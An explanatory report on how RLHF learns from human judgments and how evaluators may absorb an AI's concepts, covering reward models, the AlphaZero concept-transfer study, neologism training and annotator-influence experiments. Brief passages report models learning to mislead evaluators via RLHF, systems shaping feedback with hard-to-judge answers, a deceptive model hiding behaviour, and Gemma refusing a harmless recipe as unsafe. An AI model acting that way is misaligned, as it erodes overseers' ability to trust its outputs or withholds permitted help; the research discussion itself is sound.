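# When people adopt an AI's concepts: what happens to alignment methods that learn from human judgment

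## How AI systems learn from human judgments, and how people take up an AI's concepts

AI alignment is research that aims to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, lists learning from feedback as one of its four main areas. Developers use feedback because no one has managed to write out what people value in a form that a computer could apply to every request, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better. Developers collect these judgments and train the AI to match them. The judgments or values that a method is meant to match are its target, and the people who supply the judgments are its evaluators.

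Evaluators may also use AI systems, and users can pick up new ways of sorting and describing things from a system. If they then use these to judge the output of that system or its successor, the judgments the AI learns to match have changed, partly through the system's own influence. People disagree about whether this is a defect and, if it is, what the AI should match instead.

### From comparisons to a trained model

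The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. It starts with a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Such a program may continue a question instead of answering it, so developers first train it on examples of questions with good answers. Next, evaluators compare the language model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model. Given a question and an answer, the reward model produces a number that predicts how favorably evaluators would judge the answer. Finally, the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

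Lambert treats OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), as the canonical version. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers for the first step. For the second, they ranked batches of four to nine answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The third step used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors. A penalty kept the language model close to its starting point, since optimizing hard for a score tends to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. A limited number of human judgments thus guides a much larger amount of training, and any habit those judgments share carries over into that training.

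The step from a choice to a number usually relies on a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and players of Atari games from people's choices between video clips a second or two long. For two answers A and B it reads:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

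Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores the reward model gives the two answers, e is the constant 2.718…, and P(A over B) is the probability that an evaluator picks A.

In an invented example, a charity uses an AI assistant to draft appeals for flood relief, and evaluators compare the drafts. Letter A asks readers to give by Friday, when a matching offer ends, and letter B makes the same request without a date. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, chance that an evaluator prefers A. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give 95%.

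Training works backward from evaluators' choices to the scores. For each comparison, the developer computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the evaluator's choice. If A scores 1 higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 when the evaluator picks A and 1.31 when the evaluator picks B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average penalty. If 73 of every 100 evaluators pick A, the average is lowest when A scores about 1 higher than B. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 predict the same choices as scores of 2 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They also assume a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, because people still make some errors even when one clip is plainly better.

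### What the judgments are evidence of

The formula rests on the idea that human judgments are evidence of an underlying reward. Christiano and colleagues treat the reward as "a latent factor explaining the human's judgments". A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), likewise assumes a hidden reward that can be observed only through noisy comparisons, and warns that a reward model is a proxy, not an absolute measuring device. Both treat judgments much like a surveyor's repeated sightings of a hill, which vary even though the hill doesn't move.

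Human evaluators' judgments vary considerably. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes preference data as judgments people make under instructions, in a cultural context and often under time pressure, and adds that a labeler may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Adding evaluators reduces the effect of random variation, but if they all share a bias, adding more only makes the estimate of their biased judgment more precise.

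Agreement among evaluators also doesn't show that their judgments have no tilt. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the group left out. The models predicted the choices of familiar contractors 72.4% of the time and those of unfamiliar ones 69.6% of the time, so they had captured something the contractors had in common. Some of that could have come from the instructions they shared. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length over simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they had told contractors to reward admissions of uncertainty. If they are right, the model learned from the contractors' comparisons a concept that researchers had taught the contractors.

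Researchers accept that evaluators' judgments are subject to influence. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, say that instructions, paid work and the identity of the employer shaped the preferences they collected. But the method still treats those judgments as evidence about something that the AI did not produce. This assumption held when OpenAI's staff taught the contractors to value admissions of uncertainty, because the lesson came from outside the model. It no longer holds when evaluators learn what to value from the model itself. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, object that existing methods treat preferences as static although AI systems can influence them.

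Suppose that a year later 73 of 100 evaluators of the flood letters pick letter B. A reward model fitted to the new comparisons will score B about 1 higher than A. The mathematics is little help in telling whether the evaluators have learned something true about appeals or the assistant has persuaded them, because the comparisons and scores would be the same in either case.

Lambert describes AI feedback, in which a language model makes the comparisons instead of a person. The model may apply a constitution, which is a written list of principles supplied by the developer, or a rubric, which lists the criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. Lambert says that nobody outside the companies building the latest systems knows their balance of human and AI labels. His rule of thumb is that human data are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI labels are low-noise and high-bias, which gives developers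 a reason to keep paying for human judgment. That reason weakens if people have learned how to judge from AI systems. Fields such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, are less exposed to this problem, but no program can check whether a letter is manipulative.

### Three ways to adopt a concept

In this report, a concept is a way of sorting or describing cases. A concept can change while the word for it stays the same. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, give the examples of "motion", which an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist would both use but understand differently, and "atom", which once meant something indivisible. They also use an example from developmental psychology, in which a young child watches someone pour the same quantity of liquid into a tall thin glass and a short wide one. The child believes that the tall glass holds more because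 the child lacks the concept of volume. An adult and the child might then find it hard to agree on a fair allocation of juice, even if both want to be fair. Rane and colleagues are concerned that AI systems may lack human concepts, and they argue that people and machines must share concepts before they can share values. This report considers the reverse case, in which people adopt an AI's concepts.

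An AI-derived concept is a way of sorting or describing cases that people got from an AI system, with or without a new word for it. People adopt the concept when they use it in their own judgments. An evaluator who can recite a chatbot's definition but still judges as before has not adopted it. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that concepts split, merge, get new names and change their boundaries as explanations improve. These changes differ considerably in how they affect a target.

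The mildest case is a new word for a distinction that people already drew. The charity's evaluators have always marked down letters with an invented deadline. When someone asks the assistant to explain a revision, it calls such a deadline a "false clock", and the evaluators start using the phrase. It replaces a sentence of explanation and may help them spot the trick faster. But they still judge the letters much as they did before, so the reward model receives much the same comparisons.

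A new distinction goes further, because it can make letters that used to look alike look different. Some honest deadlines come from events, such as the river rising in November. Others come from the sender, such as the matching offer that ends on Friday because the charity and its donor picked that day. Suppose no evaluator had separated the two until the assistant's comments on drafts led them to do so. The evaluators might then see the difference clearly and still give it no weight.

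The third kind of adoption changes what an evaluative concept covers. Evaluative concepts, such as "manipulative" or "fair", carry approval or disapproval. The evaluators used to call a letter "manipulative" only if it deceived or threatened. After some months with the assistant, they apply the word to any letter whose sender chose the deadline, including letter A. They have learned no new word and no new fact about letter A, whose date is still true. But because their instructions tell them to reject manipulative letters, the result changes from 73% for A to 73% for B. The concept could as easily have narrowed. If an assistant wrote hundreds of letters with deadlines the sender chose, and described each as an ordinary reminder, evaluators might drop an objection they once had.

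In practice the three can overlap. People may adopt "false clock" as a harmless-looking word, then stretch it to cover the Friday deadline, and so redraw a boundary as well.

Vocabulary is the easiest of these to count but the least informative. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) reports a sharp rise after 2022 in AI-associated words in unscripted spoken English, but leaves open whether the rise reflects mere use of the tools or a direct influence on human language. Even a firm answer would only be about words, since people may say "delve" more often without changing how they sort cases.

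People may also pick up an AI's concepts without being taught them. *Alignment Games* (2026), a study of how people and AI systems repair misunderstandings, notes that human collaborators use examples, contrasts and rewordings to learn how the other person understands a concept. With generative AI, the system's reading of a request such as "more optimistic" usually stays implicit, and the user looks through revised outputs for one that fits. A charity worker who asks an assistant for a less pushy letter a hundred times sees a hundred examples of what it treats as less pushy. The worker could plausibly absorb some of the assistant's sense of the word, though this is a conjecture and not a finding of *Alignment Games*.

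### The feedback loop

AI systems learn from human judgments and people adopt concepts from AI systems, so the two processes can form a cycle. "Teaches" here means only that people take something up from an AI's output, whether or not the AI intends it.

1. The AI teaches. Users of the assistant come to count self-chosen deadlines as manipulative.
2. People judge. Some of those users act as evaluators, and the concept decides some of their comparisons: they pick letter B over letter A.
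3. Developers retrain the AI on those judgments. The reward model now scores letters like A lower, and the assistant writes fewer of them.
4. The AI teaches again. The new version writes and explains its letters in line with the redrawn concept, and its users meet that concept more consistently than the first users did.

Retraining on new human judgments is an ordinary part of the method. Ouyang and colleagues write that the comparison and optimization steps "can be iterated continuously", although most of their comparisons came from models at the first stage. Lambert reports that developers want comparisons of the current model's output, because different models produce different patterns of text. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training kept the system from exploiting flaws in the learned reward. A developer who used only judgments made before the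 AI influenced people would lose these benefits.

There is limited experimental evidence for the second step. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 annotators made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks, some of them with a language model's suggested labels on view. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they made them more confident and shifted their labels toward the model's own distribution. The model also scored much higher when evaluated against these labels than against labels from an ordinary human crowd. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56 on some labels. This is a small example of the circularity, because the model was evaluated against labels it had influenced. But these annotators could see the suggestions as they worked. Deferring to a visible label is weaker than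 adopting the model's concepts, which would affect how people judge even after the suggestions are gone.

The loop also requires some overlap between the people the AI influences and the people who judge it. Forty screened contractors provide little overlap. Products that ask ordinary users to choose between two answers, or to click a thumbs-up, provide more, though Lambert notes that whether developers train on such data or only use it to compare models depends on the application. Ji and colleagues raise a more adversarial possibility, that a system might influence feedback by producing answers that supervisors find hard to judge. Even without such behavior, honest explanations and people willing to learn from them are enough to start the loop.

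There are four competing views. Some people think we should learn machine concepts, because an AI may have found distinctions that humans missed. Researchers have argued this from work with chess grandmasters and the program AlphaZero. Others reply that training an AI on judgments it taught people is circular, since an AI that matches those judgments is partly matching itself. A third view is that the AI should learn to match the judgments people made before its influence, or would have made without it. A fourth is that the target should change as people change, as long as the change is legitimate, for example because it comes from learning rather than manipulation.

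They differ on three questions. Does a new concept change what people value, or only how they describe it? Does repeated feedback between people and an AI entrench the model's biases? Can an anchor, meaning something outside that feedback loop, be used to check a concept people have already adopted?

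## The view that people should learn the machine's concepts

Some researchers think people should learn the concepts that AI systems use, because people can oversee only what they can describe. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has argued for this since at least 2022. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk at an alignment workshop, Kim (2023) starts with a value she holds as a Korean, *jeong*, an attachment somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and takes time to grow. She would have to teach someone from another culture a good deal about Korea before the two of them could discuss whether to respect that value.

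### Concepts that only machines have

Kim expects the gap between people and machines to be wider, since they don't share even basics like having a family or wanting to survive. She calls the set of human concepts H and the set of machine concepts M. The two sets overlap. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in the network of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. But M also contains concepts outside H, which Kim calls "M minus H". Her example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished the commentators. Go players can perhaps explain it in hindsight, over pages of detail, but Kim says they still don't know how to generalize it.

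Kim thinks that when an AI does something nobody was prepared for, the behavior is likely to come from M minus H. If M and H were identical, people could write down the value they wanted and concentrate on the technical problem of getting a system to follow it. But a system may lack a concept that people care about, or represent it in a form they don't recognize. Kim concludes that people have to expand what they know, which she says "might be the only way" to establish communication. She also expects that people who understand more of M can build machines that represent more of H.

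Part of Kim's evidence comes from failed attempts to explain machines in human terms. For years, researchers used saliency maps, which are supposed to show how much each pixel of an image mattered to a system's answer. In 2018 Kim and her coauthors replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, which made its answers meaningless, yet the maps looked virtually the same. Kim attributes the failure to researchers pretending that M was H and explaining machines through pixels because people can see pixels. The experiment shows that the maps were poor explanations, but it is weaker evidence that machines use unfamiliar concepts, because a badly designed method would also fail on a system that used only human concepts.

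After the talk, a listener pointed out that however much people learn, some concepts still outside H might be very important for safety, and asked why Kim didn't restrict M instead. That would mean building systems that use only concepts people already have. Kim agreed that M and H will never coincide and said that some machine concepts may be impossible for people to understand, so people must choose which ones to learn. She didn't take up the idea of restricting M.

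### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose that people and machines communicate through neologisms, some to convey human concepts to machines and others to convey machine concepts to people. They worry that familiar words mislead. For example, in 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". A new label would have reminded everyone that whatever the unit tracks probably differs from human sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues also answer the objection that a long description in ordinary words would do just as well. They argue that people who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find it hard to talk about houses, and could never form a word like "houseboat".

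A language model stores each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues add one new word to the model and train only its embedding. They collect pairs of answers to prompts containing the word, where one answer shows the concept and the other doesn't. Training adjusts the embedding so that the model favors the answer that shows the concept, and the word gets its meaning from the contrast between the answers. Because the rest of the model stays fixed, it behaves exactly as it did before when a prompt leaves the word out.

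They tried this on Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. One new word stood for meeting a length requirement, either 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000. Without the new word, Gemma never met the requirement on the test instructions, however plainly the prompt stated it. Many of its answers did when the new word replaced "ensure" in the prompt. They tested another word, for diversity, with a game in which Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the number within ten tries 69% of the time. Gemma guessed 5 or 7 so often that even 100 tries gave it only about a 20% chance, and the new word raised that chance substantially.

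Both words teach a machine a human concept, which is the opposite of what Kim's argument calls for. Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word in the other direction, for Gemma's own version of "good". Gemma wrote seven answers to each of 50 instructions and scored them from 1 to 5 for quality, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one, but it refused to write one that was extremely not "good", on the grounds that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. A person can learn from this that Gemma tends to score refusals low. As a check, the researchers had Gemma score new answers of both kinds, and the "good" ones averaged 3.8 and the others 3.2. Because Gemma's scores were used for both the training and the check, this confirms only that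 the word captures what Gemma scores highly.

The group later tested whether a model can explain such a word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven concepts, including flattery, refusals and wrong answers, into a larger Gemma model. On average the words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples, though the word for long answers closed only 36%. When asked what the word for wrong answers meant, the model described it as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", though it had never seen a definition. The researchers checked the accuracy of such descriptions by putting them into prompts in place of the new words and measuring whether the same behavior followed. Descriptions that a stronger model had compiled from a questionnaire closed 83% of the gap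 on average, compared with 39% for the best single-word synonyms.

One of those synonyms is a small example of something in M minus H. Gemma had learned a word for single-sentence answers, and when the researchers asked it for synonyms, its list included "lack". No English speaker would ask for "a lack answer" and expect a short one. But that request cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and those of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym. It also shows the limit of their test, because a description can pass by changing a model's behavior even if it would mislead a person. Their measurements of models' behavior don't show whether people can learn a concept this way.

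### How the AlphaZero study found its concepts

The best evidence that people can learn machine concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four of the world's strongest players. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which proposes moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that plays out possible continuations. The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge useful for a task, and they looked for concepts behind plans, meaning deliberate sequences of moves.

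Each layer of the network turns a position into a list of numbers, its activations. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as another list of the same length, a vector v. To measure how strongly the concept is present in a position, they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. Now take a line of play that AlphaZero's search settled on and a line that it rejected. If the concept explains the choice, it should be more strongly present along the chosen line. The researchers therefore look for the v that solves this problem:

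minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every move t

Here z⁺(t) stands for the activations t moves into the chosen line, z⁻(t) for those t moves into the rejected line, and the dot for the multiply-and-add operation. Minimizing the sum pushes most entries of v to zero, which keeps the concept simple. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and the second was always higher along the chosen line while the other two were sometimes higher and sometimes lower. A vector with weight on the second entry alone would meet the condition. A vector of zeros would too, so a working version has to exclude it. The main layer in the study has 16,384 numbers rather than three. The problem is convex, meaning that a solution no small change can improve is the best overall, so standard software can solve it reliably.

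The inequality is reversed for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. The researchers also added rejected lines that branch off at later moves, to rule out vectors that fit by accident. They took positions from games in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favored ideas that AlphaZero had acquired late in its training.

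Many of the resulting vectors were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. To test whether a concept was teachable, they used as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students that learned from a concept's positions improved more than students that learned from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test for novelty, the researchers checked whether a concept's vector was easier to reconstruct from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

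The novelty filter is more objective than asking players whether an idea feels new, but it only compares games, using AlphaZero's representations of them. It could therefore count an idea as new when grandmasters already know it but it rarely appears in play. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that almost any new chess concept will resemble older, more general ones, such as giving up a piece for a better position.

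### Teaching four grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the longer preprint of the study, names the four participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received three or four concepts over three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they chose moves without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. In the third, they chose moves in new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or explained any concept in words.

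| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

All four players improved. Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). (For the fourth player, Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16.) Results rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because if each concept counts as one observation, whole-number changes in this pattern give at least about 0.3. The data are still evidence of an improvement, but much weaker evidence than the reported error implies.

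Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players. They compared concept positions with random ones only for the AI students. The natural control would be grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then took the same final test. Without that group, it is hard to tell whether the players learned a particular concept or got used to AlphaZero's style. The researchers acknowledge that the lesson may have primed players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves in general. They think grandmasters are less prone to this, since they search for unobvious moves anyway, and they call the study a proof of concept.

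Players scored a point for choosing AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. According to the 2023 preprint, grandmasters in the final phase often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but played something else, perhaps because they were more used to existing strategies. Those players had learned a machine idea without adopting it, at least for that move.

### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

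In one puzzle, White is about to make the ninth move. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, following the usual advice to bring pieces out early and control the center. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5, two squares further along the same diagonal, where it tempts Black to attack it with a pawn. The bishop then drops back to e3, the grandmaster's square. This detour takes an extra move, but it draws Black's pawn to h6, which weakens the shelter around Black's king.

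The weakness can matter later. In one continuation, White gives up the queen, which players value at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6. Players normally do this only for an immediate gain such as checkmate, but here White just continues to bring out pieces. After the sacrifice, White stands better if the pawn is on h6 and is losing if it isn't, so the grandmaster's natural move would have made the sacrifice a mistake. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever".

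A second puzzle for the same concept looks different. AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn push in front of its own king, a push that common principles discourage. Schut and colleagues describe the shared idea as using tactical weaknesses for long-term ends, often by improving where the pieces stand and holding back the opponent's plans. But they admit that it may not be clear exactly what the examples have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward. In one of the two solved puzzles, the correct move forced Black's rook into passive defense before White started play on the other side of the board. In the other, a bishop move stopped a pawn advance and activated Black's pieces.

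If this was a concept, the grandmaster learned it from examples, without having a word for it. A charity worker who reads a hundred of an assistant's revisions learns under similar conditions, but may not realize it. Examples aren't always enough. On another concept in the study, which involved playing for space on the board while behind in material, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a different puzzle afterward.

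### From chess to values

Chess games can test a concept no matter who taught it or how beautiful the player has come to find it. A player who has taken up AlphaZero's ideas can play a long match against an equally strong player who hasn't, and the rules decide each game. Kim chose chess partly because it has clear wins and losses, ratings that show who is better, and frequent tournaments that show who is currently best. She asks how, outside chess, anyone would know that a machine's knowledge exceeds human knowledge, or whom to teach, given that even good doctors disagree.

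Schut and colleagues measured agreement with AlphaZero, though chess would have let them count games won instead. This is a reasonable shortcut in chess because AlphaZero has a record of winning, but the two measures can differ. Schut and colleagues note in the preprint that AlphaZero assumes the best possible play from both sides and has no reason to finish quickly, whereas people have limited time and energy and may prefer a safer move that leaves less room for error. A move could be right for AlphaZero but wrong for a person who has to find the follow-up, which would show up in match results but not in agreement with AlphaZero.

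Evaluative concepts can't be checked against an agreed result. In the invented example, the charity's evaluators come to call letter A manipulative because the charity and its donor chose the Friday deadline. Some of what they learned can be checked, since records show who chose the date and an experiment could show whether such dates make people give sooner. But neither finding settles whether choosing the date is wrong. Counting donations wouldn't help, because a manipulative letter might well raise more money. The obvious authority on whether the letter is manipulative is the evaluators' own judgment, which the assistant has changed. Donors' regret some months later might be a substitute, but someone would have to argue that it measures the right thing.

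Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim judge a new word by whether people can use it to get something they want. Suppose a machine's "good" matches the human "good" in everything except length. A user can then ask for answers that are "good" in the machine's sense but short, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say it is easy to verify that the results are short and of high quality. This check works as long as the machine hasn't altered the user's sense of quality. If months of reading such answers have moved the user's standard toward the machine's, the results will still look good to the user, whether or not the change was an improvement.

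Supporters of machine concepts can reply without relying on anything like the chess result. Evaluators who refuse to learn a machine's concept still have to judge the outputs it describes, without seeing what sets them apart. Suppose some of the assistant's fundraising letters make refusing to give feel like a public act, and the evaluators have no concept for this. If this pressure doesn't affect them, they pick these letters as often as otherwise similar ones, so the reward model scores both kinds the same and training discourages neither. If it works on them as it works on donors, they may pick the letters that use it 73% of the time. The reward model then scores those letters about 1 higher, and the assistant learns to write more of them.

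This is a strong argument for teaching evaluators to recognize the difference, but a weaker one for having them give it as much weight as the assistant does. A chess player can test a pattern and its value together by playing, but evaluators would have to learn to spot the pressure and then decide for themselves how much it matters. It is uncertain whether people can learn a distinction from an AI without also adopting some of the AI's attitude toward it.

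It also matters who chooses the concepts people learn. In the chess study, researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero and used fixed filters to select which ones to teach the grandmasters. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues propose giving the model a larger role in teaching. A language model would keep track of what a user knows, offer explanations unprompted and adjust them over a long conversation. They imagine a chess tutor that introduces a concept under a made-up name, "super_chess_37", with puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. They want researchers to develop such methods while most models still cooperate, so that human understanding doesn't fall further behind.

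Kim and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this plan. A deceptive model could hide important behavior from its students, and the researchers think inspecting a model's internals may be a better fit for high-stakes safety work. The learner's responses become part of the method, which makes controlled comparisons very difficult, and superhuman knowledge is hard to validate directly. As a partial remedy, they suggest altering a model's internals while it explains itself and looking for explanations that contradict the effects of the changes. If the charity's assistant passed such a test, the evaluators would have reason to believe its account of what it counts as manipulative, but they would still have to decide whether to count the same things as manipulative themselves.

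## The view that learning from taught judgments is circular

Suppose the evaluators come to agree with the assistant about which letters are manipulative. The assistant will then score well when developers test it against the evaluators' judgments. Critics call this circular because the assistant's own output helped form those judgments.

The calculation itself is sound. The reward model still predicts what evaluators will pick, and may do so very well, but a good score is weaker evidence than it used to be. Two witnesses who agree about a robbery are convincing if each saw it separately, and much less so if one of them described it to the other first. Similarly, the more a model has influenced people's judgments, the less their agreement with it is evidence that the model is right. This is a matter of degree, since evaluators who learn from an assistant can still reject some of what it teaches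 them.

### Agreement can rise while the model stays the same

Suppose the charity asks its evaluators to sort 100 letters, and they flag 30 as manipulative. The assistant flags 20, including 18 of those 30. Only the evaluators flagged 12 letters and only the assistant flagged 2, so they disagree on 14 and agree on 86. The evaluators then work with the assistant for some months and adopt its criterion. When they sort the same letters again, they switch to the assistant's answer on 10 of the 14, which raises agreement to 96 out of 100 even though the assistant hasn't changed.

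Nobody can tell from the rise in agreement, from 86 letters to 96, whether the evaluators learned or were misled. If the assistant was right about all 100 letters from the start, the number the evaluators get right has risen from 86 to 96. If the evaluators were right about all 100 at first, the number they get right has fallen to 90, and the assistant is still right about only 86.

Something similar happened in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, the experiment in which annotators saw a language model's suggested labels. The main data set was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five annotators labeled each quote, and the researchers kept a label if at least three of them applied it. The kept labels matched 40% of GPT-4's labels when annotators saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they did. GPT-4's average F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although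 its labels did not change.

The change affected what the labels measured. Unaided majorities found only 4 quotes in which a speaker's motive was "basing decisions on data", while majorities who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. An analyst with the second set of labels would draw different conclusions about why New Yorkers got vaccinated. GPT-4 matched the unaided crowd especially badly on the label for health education and support, with an F1 score of 0.20, but the score rose to 0.76 when annotators had its help. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have had a different concept of that label, and that the annotators' concept became more like GPT-4's when they saw its suggestions.

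The usual quality checks would not have revealed the problem. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, the share of them that all five annotators applied rose from 8% to 38%, and researchers normally take such consensus as a sign of reliable data. Annotators failed the comprehension questions about as often as before. A second AI system would also have been a doubtful check, because the labels from Meta's Llama matched GPT-4's (0.62) better than either model's labels matched the unaided crowd's. The researchers could see the inflation only because they also had labels from people who saw no suggestions, and even those labels don't show who was right about the quotes.

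### Teaching people a criterion

Researchers can tell agreement from correctness in a computer game with known rewards. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people to judge the way a training algorithm assumes they do. Participants compared short stretches of a delivery vehicle's route and picked the one they preferred. The researchers had set the points for every event in the game, so they knew which behavior was best.

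One group learned to compare the points collected along each stretch. A second learned to also count how good the vehicle's final position was, assuming perfect play from there. A third learned neither criterion. The two criteria can conflict, because a vehicle may pick up a coin on a detour while a better driver heads straight for a goal worth far more. Each group had ten people, and each person judged 50 pairs.

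Each taught group followed its criterion more closely than the untaught group did. But when the researchers trained reward models on the choices, only the lesson about positions improved the results. Reward models from that group led to near-optimal play more often than those from the untaught group. The lesson about points made the learned reward worse and led to comparatively poor play.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also taught the criteria in one game and collected judgments in another. Only the points criterion carried over, and they suspect that the other lesson, which was harder, tired people out. A criterion may therefore spread because it is easy to apply. The groups were small, and the teachers were researchers trying to change how people expressed their preferences without changing what they wanted. Still, the result supports the critics' main point, because both lessons would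 have looked successful without the known rewards.

Training can also make people agree with a model more often without making it much more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of a model's answers after it was trained on human feedback, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

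### What retraining adds

So far the example has assumed that the assistant stays the same. A defender could reply that developers keep retraining such systems, so if the evaluators still have some independent judgment, retraining will move the assistant back toward it. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much this helps.

Put the standards of the evaluators and the model on a line, with the people starting at 0 and the model at 1. The position could stand for how much weight a deadline chosen by the sender gets. In each round, the people move a share *a* of the distance toward the model, and retraining moves the model a share *b* of the distance toward the people. If h is the people's position and m the model's, then:

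new h = h + a(m − h)

new m = m + b(h − m)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, the model gives way four times as readily as the people do:

| Round | People | Model | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.30 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| In the end | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The end point follows from a quantity that never changes, b × h + a × m. In each round the people's move adds ab(m − h) to it, and the model's move subtracts the same amount. When the two finally meet at a common position, that position must be:

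(b × people's start + a × model's start) / (a + b)

Here that is (0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 1) / 0.5, or 0.2. If the people were right at the start, a fifth of the model's bias remains, and the people now share it. If the model was right, the people have learned a fifth of what they could have learned from it, and retraining has removed the rest from the model. Either way, the people and the model no longer disagree, so a developer who looks for disagreement will find nothing to correct.

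More rounds would change nothing, and slower influence would only delay the result. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.04, both still end at 0.2, because the result depends on the ratio of the two shares. If b were 0.9 and a were still 0.1, only a tenth of the bias would remain.

The outcome is different if something outside the loop keeps influencing the people. Suppose the evaluators reread a regulator's guidance before every session, and this also moves them some share of the way toward a fixed reference. However small that share is, the people and the model can stop changing only when both match the reference. With a share of 0.1 and a reference at 0, the people drift out to about 0.15 in the first few rounds and then move back toward 0. After 30 rounds, the people and the model are both within 0.03 of the reference.

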